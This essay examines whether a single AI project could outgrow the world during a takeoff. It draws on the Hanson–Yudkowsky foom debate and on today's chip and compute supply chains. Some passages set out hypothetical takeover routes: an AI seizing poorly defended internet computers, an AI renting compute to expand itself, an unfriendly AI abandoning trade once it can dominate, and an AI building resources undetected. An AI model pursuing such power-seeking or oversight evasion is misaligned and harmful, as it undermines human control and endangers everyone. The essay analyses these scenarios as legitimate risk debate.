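# How dependence on outside suppliers affects whether one AI project could outgrow the world

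## What does it mean for an AI takeoff to depend on outside inputs?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Since at least 2008, people have disagreed about whether a single company or laboratory could leave everyone else behind during that period. Part of the disagreement is about purchases, because an AI developer buys most of what it works with and may have trouble outgrowing the world it buys from.

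If researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, worked out how to build a much better model, they would own the design but would need a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months to train it, and more chips afterwards to serve customers. Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and others own the power stations that supply it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" its models depends on getting ever more computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI products, and Anthropic warned that they could put their own needs first.

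The companies that rent out computing power depend on a longer chain of suppliers. A chip begins with a designer, such as Nvidia, which works out the circuits and sells the product but leaves the manufacturing to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. It prints the finest patterns using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Other firms add memory chips and assemble the parts into servers. The servers go into data centres, many of which belong to hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres and rent out computing power. A power plant has to supply each data centre with electricity for as long as it runs. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all hyperscalers, building custom AI chips as a hedge against Nvidia. Even so, Amazon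 has turned to TSMC, Marvell and Intel to make silicon for its data centres.

For Anthropic, nearly everything in that chain is an outside input, something a project needs but does not produce itself. "Project" is the usual word for the group whose growth is in question, most often one AI company. Outside inputs also include the skilled people it hires, the data it trains on, its investors' money and the research that other groups publish. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a project can keep running, growing and improving without such inputs, and complete self-sufficiency is called autarky. Having many suppliers does not make a project self-sufficient. Anthropic spent years building software that moves its work among four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It now depends less on any one of these suppliers but still depends about as much as before on the four as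 a group.

### Local takeoff, global takeoff and foom

Writers use "takeoff" in several ways. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, says it ends with a system capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of rival usages, starts from a looser definition, the way the world changes as powerful AI arrives. For outside inputs, the most important distinction is between local and global takeoff. In a local takeoff, one project, company or country pulls far ahead of all others, while in a global takeoff the gains spread across the economy and many projects advance more or less together.

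Foom is a nickname for a very fast local takeoff in which an AI improves itself. The word comes from a debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's definition, in which "fast" means weeks or hours and the resulting AI can quickly deliver technology that would take humans decades.

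Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued there through late 2008. Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools in private, use the better tools to improve them again, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Dozens of posts followed, including guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and MIRI collected the whole exchange in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

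Early in his disagreement with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. A hand-coded AI is one that programmers write out themselves. Today's models instead learn from data on enormous numbers of chips, so purchases from outside suppliers matter more now than they did in Hanson's scenario.

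Hanson, unlike Yudkowsky, doubted that one AI project would take off while the rest of the world stood still. He did think change could be fast. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that he has argued machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, which would be a takeoff by anyone's standard. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a popular retelling, says that Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, with various people inventing and improving various technologies over decades or centuries. This is right about the many contributors but misleading about the speed.

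Hanson raised the issue of outside inputs within the first week of his debate with Yudkowsky. He listed interdependence among the factors that decide how far the best firm in a race will outrun the others. When firms need inputs from each other, part of a winner's gain goes to its suppliers, which narrows the gap. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list, but he and Hanson disagreed about how much a project with advanced AI would still depend on others.

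### Share and self-sufficiency

A project could hold a large share of the world's AI but manage poorly if everyone else stopped dealing with it, and the reverse is also possible. People confuse share with self-sufficiency because both sound like measures of dominance.

Imagine a company called Alder that runs nine tenths of the world's AI computation and has the best models and most of the customers. It rents all its buildings, buys all its chips from other companies, and gets all its electricity from a utility. Despite its dominance, Alder would shut down the same day if the utility disconnected it. If the chip deliveries stopped, it would stay the same size and others would catch up.

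Birch is a hypothetical research station in a remote valley. It has a small dam, a workshop that makes slow, old-fashioned chips from local materials, and a modest AI system that manages both. No such place exists, since even a crude chip line needs purified gases and chemicals that are hard to make. Birch could run for decades with the road closed, but it holds perhaps a millionth of the world's AI, so nobody outside the valley has any reason to worry about it.

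Anyone with good enough records could calculate Alder's share now. Its self-sufficiency depends on what would happen if trade stopped, so finding out requires either cutting Alder off or reasoning about what would follow. The answer also depends on whether anyone would want to cut it off, and Alder's suppliers would immediately lose most of their AI business if they did.

A local takeoff is a claim that one project's share would suddenly grow. In the classic version, the project starts with almost nothing. Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* summarizes Yudkowsky's scenario as a "small project machine in a basement" that becomes able to take over the world in something like a weekend. In a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, excerpted on Luke Muehlhauser's website, a small team starts with resources that are "tiny on a global scale". The team and its AI then become better than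 the rest of the world combined at key tasks of innovation or theft. Such a project's share would have to grow from Birch's level to beyond Alder's.

The definition of a local takeoff allows a project to buy its inputs, and Alder bought all of its own. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, Anthropic took in a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, and a company that earns more from its chips than it pays for them can keep ordering more. But its suppliers can raise their prices, serve a rival first, or sell a better chip to every project at once. Self-sufficiency matters to a local takeoff because it removes these ways for a project to lose its gains to suppliers and rivals. How much a project loses this way is an empirical question about particular inputs.

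Self-sufficiency also comes in degrees. Yudkowsky made this point about nanotechnology, tiny machines that might one day build copies of themselves. A machine might manufacture 25% of itself, or 90%, or 99%, and still need "one last expensive computer chip" from outside. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* takes a similar scale from the engineer Eric Drexler and applies it to AI. The scale runs from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself, with little outside help. A project that makes 99% of what it uses can still depend on its suppliers as much as one that makes nothing, because if the missing 1% is the chips, it can't keep growing without them.

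### Running, growing and improving

A project can need outsiders to keep running, to grow, or to improve.

Running an AI project means continuing its current work with the same models on the same chips. This takes electricity, cooling, network connections, some staff and enough cash for the rent. Losing any of these inputs would soon stop the project. The models stop immediately if the power fails, but if the project can't pay rent, they can run until the landlord cuts off access.

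To grow, an AI project needs more chips, buildings and power, and the capital to pay for them, all arranged well ahead. Anthropic (2026) announced in April a deal with Google and Broadcom for chip capacity that would start to come online in 2027. A shortage of these inputs doesn't shut a project down, but growing demand starts to strain it. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* describes Anthropic's sales more than doubling in two months while its products became less reliable, because server capacity lagged behind demand.

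A project can depend on an input without running short of it. Anthropic, for example, cannot fund its expansion from its own money, so it depends on lenders. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* found that institutional investors were willing to lend against the company's long-term commitments, with Google and Broadcom making repayment more dependable, and concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It could become one if investors grew less willing to lend.

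Improvement means getting more ability out of each chip, or getting better chips. It needs ideas, data and skilled people, and in most industries most of these come from outside any one group. Yudkowsky gave a numerical example when explaining why Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse, never came to dominate the computer industry. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%, because the other 99% still arrives at the old pace.

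An AI project can depend on chip purchases to keep running, to grow, and to improve. It runs on the chips it already has, grows when it gets more, and improves when it gets better-designed ones. Yudkowsky observed that someone in Engelbart's position needed Intel for hardware and the electric company for power, and could not make either better or cheaper as long as outsiders produced them.

The distinction matters when supply fails. A project that stops receiving new chips can run for years on those it has. It cannot grow much, though its researchers may still find ways to get more from the same hardware. A project that loses access to other people's research still has plenty of machines but fewer new ideas to try on them. The distinction weakens over time, because chips fail and a project eventually has to buy replacements just to stay the same size.

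### A company, its suppliers or a country

How much a project depends on outside inputs varies with where one draws its boundary. If the project is Anthropic alone, almost all the hardware is an outside input. The company has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct to set up data centres, but partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing power from them. If the project is Google, much of the supply chain is internal, because Google trains its own models, designs its own AI chips and owns data centres to put them in, although it still needs an outside foundry to make the chips.

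One could also count Anthropic and its suppliers as a single project. Together they are far more self-sufficient than Anthropic alone, but they are hardly a group, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each invested in Anthropic, and each both buys its models and competes with it. If they all pulled ahead of the world together, the winners would include Anthropic's main rivals, which is very different from one isolated project outgrowing everyone else.

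Yudkowsky considered groups of different sizes, depending on the argument. He noted that no individual, localised group or country had ever used an advantage in computing to gain control of the world. He also remarked that humanity is in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, though it doesn't feel especially fast to humans, and suggested keeping the word for things that go very fast relative to the observer. Hanson's doubts applied most directly to one small team with one AI. A reader could therefore agree with Hanson about laboratories and still think that a country might outgrow the rest of the world.

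Analysts of geopolitics usually study countries or blocs rather than single companies. The research organisation RAND has modelled competing blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up, to find when the gap between them closes and when it grows past recovery. A bloc can contain many of the suppliers that a company has to pay. The United States has chip designers, hyperscalers and power plants, so an American project counted as part of the country has fewer outside inputs than one counted alone. The country still relies on the Netherlands for EUV machines and on Taiwan for many of its chips.

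## Why did Hanson doubt that one project could outgrow the economy around it?

Hanson doubted a local takeoff mainly because he thought it assumed that one part of the world would need much less from the rest than anything does today. He made this argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), an essay that he revised in 2001 and reposted in shortened form on 27 November 2008, about two weeks into his debate with Yudkowsky. He was writing for people who, like him, expected very large changes in the coming century, and he thought six of their favourite predictions shared this assumption: space colonies, small factories that can make almost anything, AI that can pass for a human in conversation, digital credentials that keep a person's relationships separate, privately chosen law, and a "local singularity", his name at the time for a local takeoff.

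His argument against a local takeoff has six steps:

1. Modern people are rich because of a worldwide division of labour.
2. Advances in each part of the world depend on advances in the other parts.
3. In the past, when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.
4. A local takeoff would therefore need an unusual technology. A small group would have to be able to keep improving it using only advances in that same technology, and those improvements alone would have to be enough to take over the world.
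5. The world has not yet seen a technology like that.
6. Future software, factories and colonies will therefore probably depend on everyone else much more than futurists imagine.

Hanson's evidence for the first step is ordinary trade. People buy goods made far away, using parts from other distant places and materials from others still. Shipping all of this costs much less than people gain by letting each place specialise. The division of labour also speeds up improvement, because specialists get better at their work faster when they are near each other.

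His example for the second step was computer chips. Each generation of smaller chips is harder to design than the last, and progress continues because a richer world can spend more on the problem. Chip designers get their budgets from customers outside the industry, such as banks and film studios. A group that cut itself off from the wider economy would lose this growing revenue as well as the parts it used to import.

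Hanson still thought it reasonable to imagine another jump in the rate of growth. The world economy had doubled about every fifteen years over the previous century, compared with every thousand years before the industrial revolution and every two hundred thousand before farming. But he thought the parts of the world economy grow together.

### Isolated groups and connected groups

Technology keeps making small groups more capable, but Hanson doubted that one of them would eventually need nobody else. He argued that technology also helps small groups that trade, and that these remain far more capable than isolated ones. Birch, the imaginary research station in a closed valley, would be much better off if a better AI doubled the speed of the chips from its workshop. But a station of the same size with an open road could use the same AI to design chips, pay TSMC to make them, and end up with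 hardware that Birch couldn't match in decades.

Hanson's comparison explains why isolation is expensive, but people might still choose it for other reasons. Hanson noted during the debate that governments sometimes favour local production to avoid depending on foreigners. Secrecy is another reason, and Hanson's imaginary company UberTool depended on it. A group that expected to win everything might also accept years of higher costs.

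Hanson also suggested why futurists overlook the expense. Human cells make most of what they need internally, and until a few centuries ago most people lived in small groups that supplied nearly everything for themselves. Worldwide specialisation is much more recent. He proposed that human intuitions haven't adjusted to it, and that futurists, perhaps without noticing, picture the future as a self-sufficient tribe with better equipment.

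Hanson's clearest example was space colonies. European settlers could farm in the Americas because their methods worked there and farming communities supplied most of their own needs. Few Earth technologies work in space, and freight to orbit costs far more than freight on the ground, so a space colony would have to make almost everything itself. Hanson pointed out that self-sufficient colonies in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, but hardly anyone wants to build those either.

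Hanson roughly estimated how much the small factories could save. When he wrote, manufacturing took about 15% of GDP, and the physical capital used in it, such as machines and buildings, took about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly cheapen only the physical capital. Even if that became free, the direct saving would be about 5% of GDP, because someone would still have to check quality, handle waste and fix breakdowns. To make nearly all of manufacturing cheap, engineers would have to automate that work too, inside a single device, and Hanson thought this required AI far more advanced than anything available. Anyone who expects such AI could therefore dispute his conclusion, although Yudkowsky, commenting on the reposted essay, expected automation to increase gradually rather than all at once.

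A story about why people hold a belief is weak evidence that the belief is false. Hanson knew that critics could tell similar stories about him, and he called this one plausible rather than proven. The six steps don't depend on his being right about the tribe.

### How much Hanson claimed

In the essay, Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow the economy but did not rule it out. He wrote that high levels of autarky are "not physically impossible", and that the question is whether people will think the benefits outweigh the costs. He began his conclusion with "I suspect". His 2008 estimate of the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI was also low but not zero, at under 1%.

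Hanson extended the argument to larger groups. In September 1999 he told a mailing list that people usually feared something small, such as a laboratory, taking over. A correspondent thought it would take at least a small country or a major corporation, and more likely a large country. Hanson answered "fair enough" in his email *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (1999) and changed the essay, which now refers to a small country or large corporation. So his doubts apply to a company like today's Anthropic as well as to a small project.

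Hanson came closest to describing a local takeoff himself in his paper *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*. The most radical of the five scenarios has a local factory that can copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson wrote that this could give a large, sudden and destabilising cost advantage to the first commercial or military power to achieve it. The size of the advantage would depend on what production cost just beforehand. Its suddenness would depend on how fast the factory copies itself, how far ahead the first group is, and whether anyone has designs ready for it to build. He thought the milder scenarios more likely. Still, such a factory is close to the kind of technology in step 4, so Hanson had a fairly definite idea of what would prove him wrong.

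### Engelbart's tools and the theory of cities

UberTool's plan relied on what Hanson called aiding, in which people use one type of tool when improving another. When tools aid each other in a short circle, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. In his debate posts, which he and Yudkowsky later collected, Hanson wrote that these bursts usually run out fast, and that only three in human history had been big enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

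Of the people Hanson knew of, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that the project would have gone much better if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

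Engelbart never suggested that his team could take over the world, so his failure to do so is a weak test of whether one project could. Yudkowsky explained that failure in much the same way as Hanson, with his example of a group that creates only 1% of the progress it uses. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would be in Engelbart's position.

In a 2010 post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", Hanson made fun of the idea that one great insight could replace thousands of small ones. He cited an estimate that the land under most of New York City and nearby parts of New Jersey was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Nobody deeply understands how the city produces that value. He imagined geniuses finding a mathematical theory of cities, building a perfect city, selling its land for trillions, and spending the money on better theories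 and eventually on a war machine. Hanson saw no reason to worry about this, because cities work well when people get a lot of details right, and he thought minds were similar.

This objection is separate from dependence on suppliers. A project that makes everything it needs could still improve slowly if there are no great insights to find, and one that buys everything could leap ahead if there are some. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when much of it comes from a few crucial steps.

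The way companies now build AI complicates the comparison with cities. Given enough data and chips, training produces the details of a large language model without anyone working them out by hand. One project can therefore get an enormous number of details right at once, which Hanson thought took a whole community, but it needs other people's writing and hardware to do so.

### Factories and hockey sticks

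Futurists of the 1970s expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on big machines. They overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines, and people bought personal computers instead. In "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson argued that a later generation of futurists had overgeneralized from this episode and now expected everything, including factories, to become small and local. He noted that computing was already becoming less local again in 2008, and hyperscalers have since centralized it much further.

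Several competing factors determine how local production is. When a plant processes bulk materials, its capacity grows with its volume, while the cost of its machinery grows roughly with its surface area. If output rises by a factor of *n*, machinery costs rise by about *n*^(2/3), so a plant with 1,000 times the output spends only about 100 times as much on machinery, or a tenth as much per tonne. But a few big plants have to ship their products further than many small local ones, which can also offer more variety, try more methods and deliver sooner. Hanson thought nobody could predict how local production would be from just one or two of these factors.

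He added that manufacturers often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, and that where patents and similar protections are weak, they may prefer to sell parts and keep their methods secret. A project trying to make its own chips might therefore be unable to buy complete instructions. Hanson told Yudkowsky in the comments that the less manufacturing is done locally, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs undetected.

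"Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" concerns forecasts, common in start-up business plans, in which growth stays flat for a while and then shoots up. Hanson imagined a founder who tries many models of future demand and finds that they fall into two groups, one with slow growth and one with explosive growth. The founder argues that even a 0.1% chance of explosive growth justifies the investment. If the prize were $2 billion, that chance would be worth $2 million on paper, twice a $1 million investment. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, regardless of how many models allow for it.

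Hanson thought Yudkowsky was making a similar mistake by counting the ways AI growth could feed on itself. Ordinary economies are full of such loops. Larger populations produce more inventors, and cheaper transport lets the economy specialise more, which improves transport again. Hanson expected more sudden jumps in growth, since human history shows three. But he expected them to be worldwide unless the new barriers to sharing information were more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees than those around early farming and industry. Chimpanzees could not copy humans, whereas farmers and manufacturers could copy their neighbours. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether an AI project's rivals would be more like the chimpanzees or the farmers and manufacturers.

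### Which steps hold up

Steps 1 and 2 describe the economy as it is and are hard to dispute. Step 3 is a broad claim about history, and Hanson gave no data for it in the essay. Step 5 was true in 1999 and still seems to be, since even the fastest-improving AI runs on chips, power and money from elsewhere. Step 6 is an extrapolation, because all the evidence for it comes from a world in which humans did the specialised work. An AI company might one day run millions of specialists on its own computers.

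Step 4 is the weakest because a buyer can outgrow the suppliers it depends on if they keep selling. During the industrial revolution, Britain imported all the raw cotton for its leading industry and still became richer than the places that grew it. But this took decades, other countries copied British methods, and Britain never came close to outproducing the rest of the world combined.

AI companies have grown much faster than Britain did. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion by August 2026, a fiftyfold increase in under three years. Growth sped up over that period, from about threefold a year to more than sevenfold. Nvidia, TSMC and the hyperscalers were already far too large to grow that fast.

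So companies that buy nearly all their inputs can outgrow their suppliers, at least while they are much smaller, by taking a larger share of what the suppliers make. This gets harder as that share nears 100%. Outgrowing suppliers also falls far short of outgrowing the economy. The $105 billion is equivalent to roughly a thousandth of world output, and two rivals share it.

A project can also trade with everyone and still keep its best work to itself. One reader of the reposted essay gave the example of Google, which takes in ideas and goods from the rest of the world but doesn't share everything it builds with them. This objection is stronger than the hidden valley story because such a company gets most of the benefits of connection while sharing only some of the benefits of its inventions with rivals.

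One of Hanson's more specific forecasts has held up poorly. He thought knowledge in software depended too much on its context to be both broad and cheap, and he suspected that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation. Companies now sell models with the breadth he thought impractical, which can converse, translate and write software. His essay treats a self-contained mind and a self-contained producer as two forms of autarky. So far AI developers have achieved only the first, and they depend on suppliers about as much as he would have predicted.

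### Hanson's restatements since 2011

After debating Yudkowsky in person in 2011, Hanson put more weight on the historical record. In *Foom Debate, Again* he responded to Yudkowsky's complaint that people pick a favourite analogy and stick to it. He called the arrivals of humans, farming and industry a "useful if weak" guide to sudden, lasting jumps in growth. The gains spread more equally each time, and the jumps seem to have come mainly from better ways to share innovations. Dozens of other factors came and went over the same few million years without causing a jump, so he thought an AI's ability to redesign itself was unlikely to cause one either. Three cases are a very small sample, though, and in the first, humans pulled far ahead of every other primate.

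In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson asked how one small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else is already trying as hard as they can. If better software makes it easier to write more software, that helps people outside the project too. A project can hide its work to stop others from building on it, but then it gives up revenue that would help it grow. Hanson could see a plausible case for sudden gains in emulations of human brains, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful.

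The point about revenue is a partial answer to the example of Google, since hoarding costs money. But OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of that cost by selling access to their models while keeping the inner workings of the best ones private.

Hanson's *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) says that a believer in foom has to accept that one small team will overtake everyone else within hours to months, by innovation or by theft. Machines could become very smart, and soon, and a world full of them could grow very fast, without this happening. A thief gets outside inputs without making them or paying for them, so a project that could steal large amounts of computing power and keep it would escape much of the argument in the 1999 essay, which is about the advantages of trade.

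In *Foom update* (2022), Hanson observed that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a new thing before working out how to control it, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about cars. Seven weeks later, in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he returned to lumpiness, writing that foom would need progress to be much lumpier than it has been for innovation in general or for AI in particular, and that the leading machine learning systems were then close to each other in ability. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, a LessWrong post, traces the disagreement to the big lump, which Hanson calls a postulate and Yudkowsky claims to derive from general principles.

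A year later, Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) described three things as quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project for long. A reader replied that the first two tend to come together, because an AI that could improve itself would make fast progress. With a 5% chance of each, for example, all three would coincide about once in 8,000 cases if they were independent, but once in 400 if the first two always came together.

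Hanson also wrote in 2023 that past trends suggest the next great transition will take roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers with the example of a 100-megaton nuclear bomb. If one bomb could wreck the world economy, it would break every historical trend within minutes, but nobody would take those trends as evidence that the bomb was safe. This is a fair reply when people already understand the mechanism, as they do with bombs. But whether a single project could set off a foom at all is still in dispute, so past growth trends are still some evidence.

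His record on AI is mixed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the AI boom of the time did not seem different from earlier ones, but it has since gone far beyond them. On the speed of a takeoff, however, opinion has moved towards him. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people still find an overnight foom plausible, partly because experiments take time to run, and that they worry more about AI compressing three years of progress into one. Hanson's arguments are strongest against the idea that a small team could take over in a weekend. A company that already earns tens of billions of dollars and has a year can buy a great deal from its suppliers, and he never estimated how much those suppliers would slow it down.

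## How did Yudkowsky answer?

Yudkowsky accepted much of what Hanson wrote about suppliers. On 27 November 2008, the day Hanson reposted his essay on autarky, Yudkowsky published "Total Nano Domination", about what happens when a group makes its own inputs. His remark about Engelbart's dependence on Intel and the electric company comes from this post, where he added that building a chip plant as good as Intel's would cost a great deal. He also granted that a secretive group's improvements would spread only through the work it did itself.

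Yudkowsky used "cascade" for a chain in which one improvement makes further improvements easier, and he described its strength with *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a uranium pile, *k* is the average number of new fissions each fission sets off, and in a cascade it is the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.9, 100 improvements lead to 90 more, then 81, and the chain fades out after about 1,000 in total. If *k* is 1.1, they lead to 110, then 121, and the chain keeps growing. Buying from outsiders lowers *k*. Suppose a group's improvements would have a *k* of 1.6 if everyone used them, but half the work they could speed up happens inside other companies. The group's own *k* is then 0.8, so its cascade dies out.

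Yudkowsky concluded that the more a group does in-house, the more plausible a foom becomes, but he didn't think in-house production was enough. He doubted that Engelbart's team would have taken off even with its own chip plant and power station, because the feedback loop from using computers to make better computers was too weak.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that a project will struggle to outgrow others if it gets most of its progress from them. Yudkowsky thought an advanced AI project could avoid this problem. He argued that it would need little knowledge from other projects. He accepted that it would need outside hardware and materials, but expected it to get them so quickly and quietly that the need would hardly matter.

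### Swallowing the supply chain

In Yudkowsky's phrase, a technology swallows its supply chain when it takes over the work that suppliers used to do. His example was a nanofactory, an imaginary machine that builds things atom by atom, including solar cells and copies of itself. He compared what would happen if someone in 1950 received a modern computer full of software or a nanofactory with a library of finished designs. The computer would probably not let anyone, even the Soviet Union, take over the world, because nobody in 1950 could make more chips like those inside it. The nanofactory might, because its owner could make as many more nanofactories as they needed.

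Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one finishing a week early. He cited an estimate that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But the winner would still need weapons or some other means of control, which somebody would have to design and debug. He also expected machines to become self-copying by degrees. For these reasons, he was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, without giving any one state a sudden advantage.

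Yudkowsky was more worried about a project that did its own research as well as its own manufacturing. Such a project might use emulations, which are software copies of human minds, as researchers and run them on hardware from its own factories. Faster hardware would then make its researchers faster.

Yudkowsky thought this would make races less stable even if everyone started level. When a laboratory today announces a battery that is 50% better, someone has to build a plant before the battery matters, so rivals have years to respond. If nanofactories could refit every weapon within minutes, the same announcement could start a military crisis. He gave a more extreme example with emulations running at 10,000 times human speed, which would do about a year of work in fifty minutes. A state that made its emulations 50% faster fifty minutes before anyone else would gain an extra half-year of research.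 If it used the time to find two more 50% improvements, its emulations would be about 3.4 times as fast as at the start, and its rivals would have had less than an hour to catch up.

Yudkowsky named two conditions under which one project would not outgrow the world. Competing projects might trade all their advances, or each might get most of its research from outside, so that a private 50% gain would not lead to much further gain. Hanson expected roughly these conditions to hold.

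In the comments, Hanson asked whether the emulation scenario required extremely local production, with one team's factories doubling in much less than a day until the team had more researchers than all the others combined. Yudkowsky answered that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and about a megawatt of electricity would be enough. The team would already have the computers when its emulations started working. This makes the scenario easier to believe, but it also means that the team has already received what it needs from the economy that developed nanocomputers, rather than becoming independent of its suppliers by out-producing them.

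Two days later, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson objected to treating a new technology as a fight for total victory. He argued that any major technology lets some people gain a lot, and that firms can safely depend on one another when they expect others to seek ordinary profits. He asked why AI was different. Yudkowsky replied that AI was naturally winner-take-all. He imagined an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead that could either trade, worth 10 units to it, or take over the universe, worth 1,000. This explains why such an AI would stop trading once it could win, but not how it would get a decisive lead while it still depended on trade.

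### Renting or seizing computers

In "Hard Takeoff", on 2 December, Yudkowsky considered an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then studies the software that runs the internet and takes over all the poorly defended computers. It could also expand legally by finding a service with almost unlimited demand, renting huge amounts of computing power, and using only half of it to pay the bills.

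He supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement to its code would also have a larger effect because it would run on 10,000 times as many machines. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it is large enough to sustain a chain reaction, even though the physics of each fission stays the same.

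Yudkowsky accepted that the AI would depend on hardware it did not make, but he assumed the machines were already built and easy to get. He had a further reason to think so, now called a hardware overhang, in which computers could do far more than current software gets out of them, so a software breakthrough brings immediate gains. A processor in 2008 could perform about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires a hundred or two hundred times a second at most. Yudkowsky suspected that the right software could produce a mind roughly as formidable as a human's on a desktop computer of that time, or even one from 1996. He called this a very rough guess with no real numbers behind it.

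When they debated in person in 2011, Hanson pointed out that other people have fast computers too. A project with cheap hardware has no advantage over a rival with the same hardware unless it also has far better software. A hardware overhang makes a software lead more valuable but does not create one.

Hanson conceded that an overhang could make one kind of project, brain emulation, dangerous. Once an emulation works at all, it is as capable as a person, and its owner can copy it. If computing power were already cheap when a group solved the last problem, the group could run many copies at once. Hanson thought this fairly unlikely, because he expected computing power to be the last thing to become cheap enough. The order also matters for secrecy. If brain scanning came last, he expected a large consortium to form and pay for the scan, whereas a breakthrough in modelling brain cells would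 be harder to see coming.

Yudkowsky's legal route is now an ordinary business. Anthropic's revenue is about twice what it spends on computing, so the revenue from half of its computing power could pay for all of it. But the company's growth depends on chips that others have yet to make. A sudden 10,000-fold jump is possible only for a project that uses less than a ten-thousandth of the world's suitable computers, and the leading AI companies have long used more than that. A tiny project could still make the jump, but it would start far behind them. The overhang argument holds up best in another form, in which better software gets much more out of the chips a project already has.

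### Trading what AIs have learned

Yudkowsky came closest to denying dependence on outside suppliers altogether in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", on 3 December. He thought AIs would have trouble trading improvements at all, whereas Hanson had expected AIs to advance together as their makers bought, sold and copied improvements.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Even if both run the same program, each stores its thoughts in what is in effect a private language, and they need a shared one before they can exchange ideas. AIs with different designs would find this harder still. In 2008, programmers could get raw data, such as databases of chess games, but nobody sold ready-made knowledge that would work inside any AI. It was easier to let each new program learn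 everything from scratch.

Yudkowsky also expected improvements to an AI's code to be hard to transfer between projects, because a change that helps one design may be meaningless in another. General insights would transfer more easily, but an AI would have to understand AI theory to use them, and he thought an AI that could do that would already have taken off. Until then, each project's gains would stay within that project and compound.

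Hanson answered three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He argued that most new technologies start out in a confusing variety of forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on a few standards. Academic researchers have little reason to make their systems compatible, since they mainly want to publish papers, but companies with customers try much harder. People who start from scratch rarely beat an established group whose members share improvements. He pointed to Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense by entering huge numbers of facts by hand, as an attempt to build content that others could share.

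The next day, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson separated an AI's architecture (its few most basic features) from its content (the many small pieces that people can add or replace). If AI improves mostly by gaining content, and developers share it, the whole industry could grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. He called this question of locality "the real sticking point" between him and Yudkowsky. One project could pull ahead if it found a rapid series of powerful insights into architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled its abilities would multiply them by 2^20, or about a million, but he thought a takeover would require far more than that.

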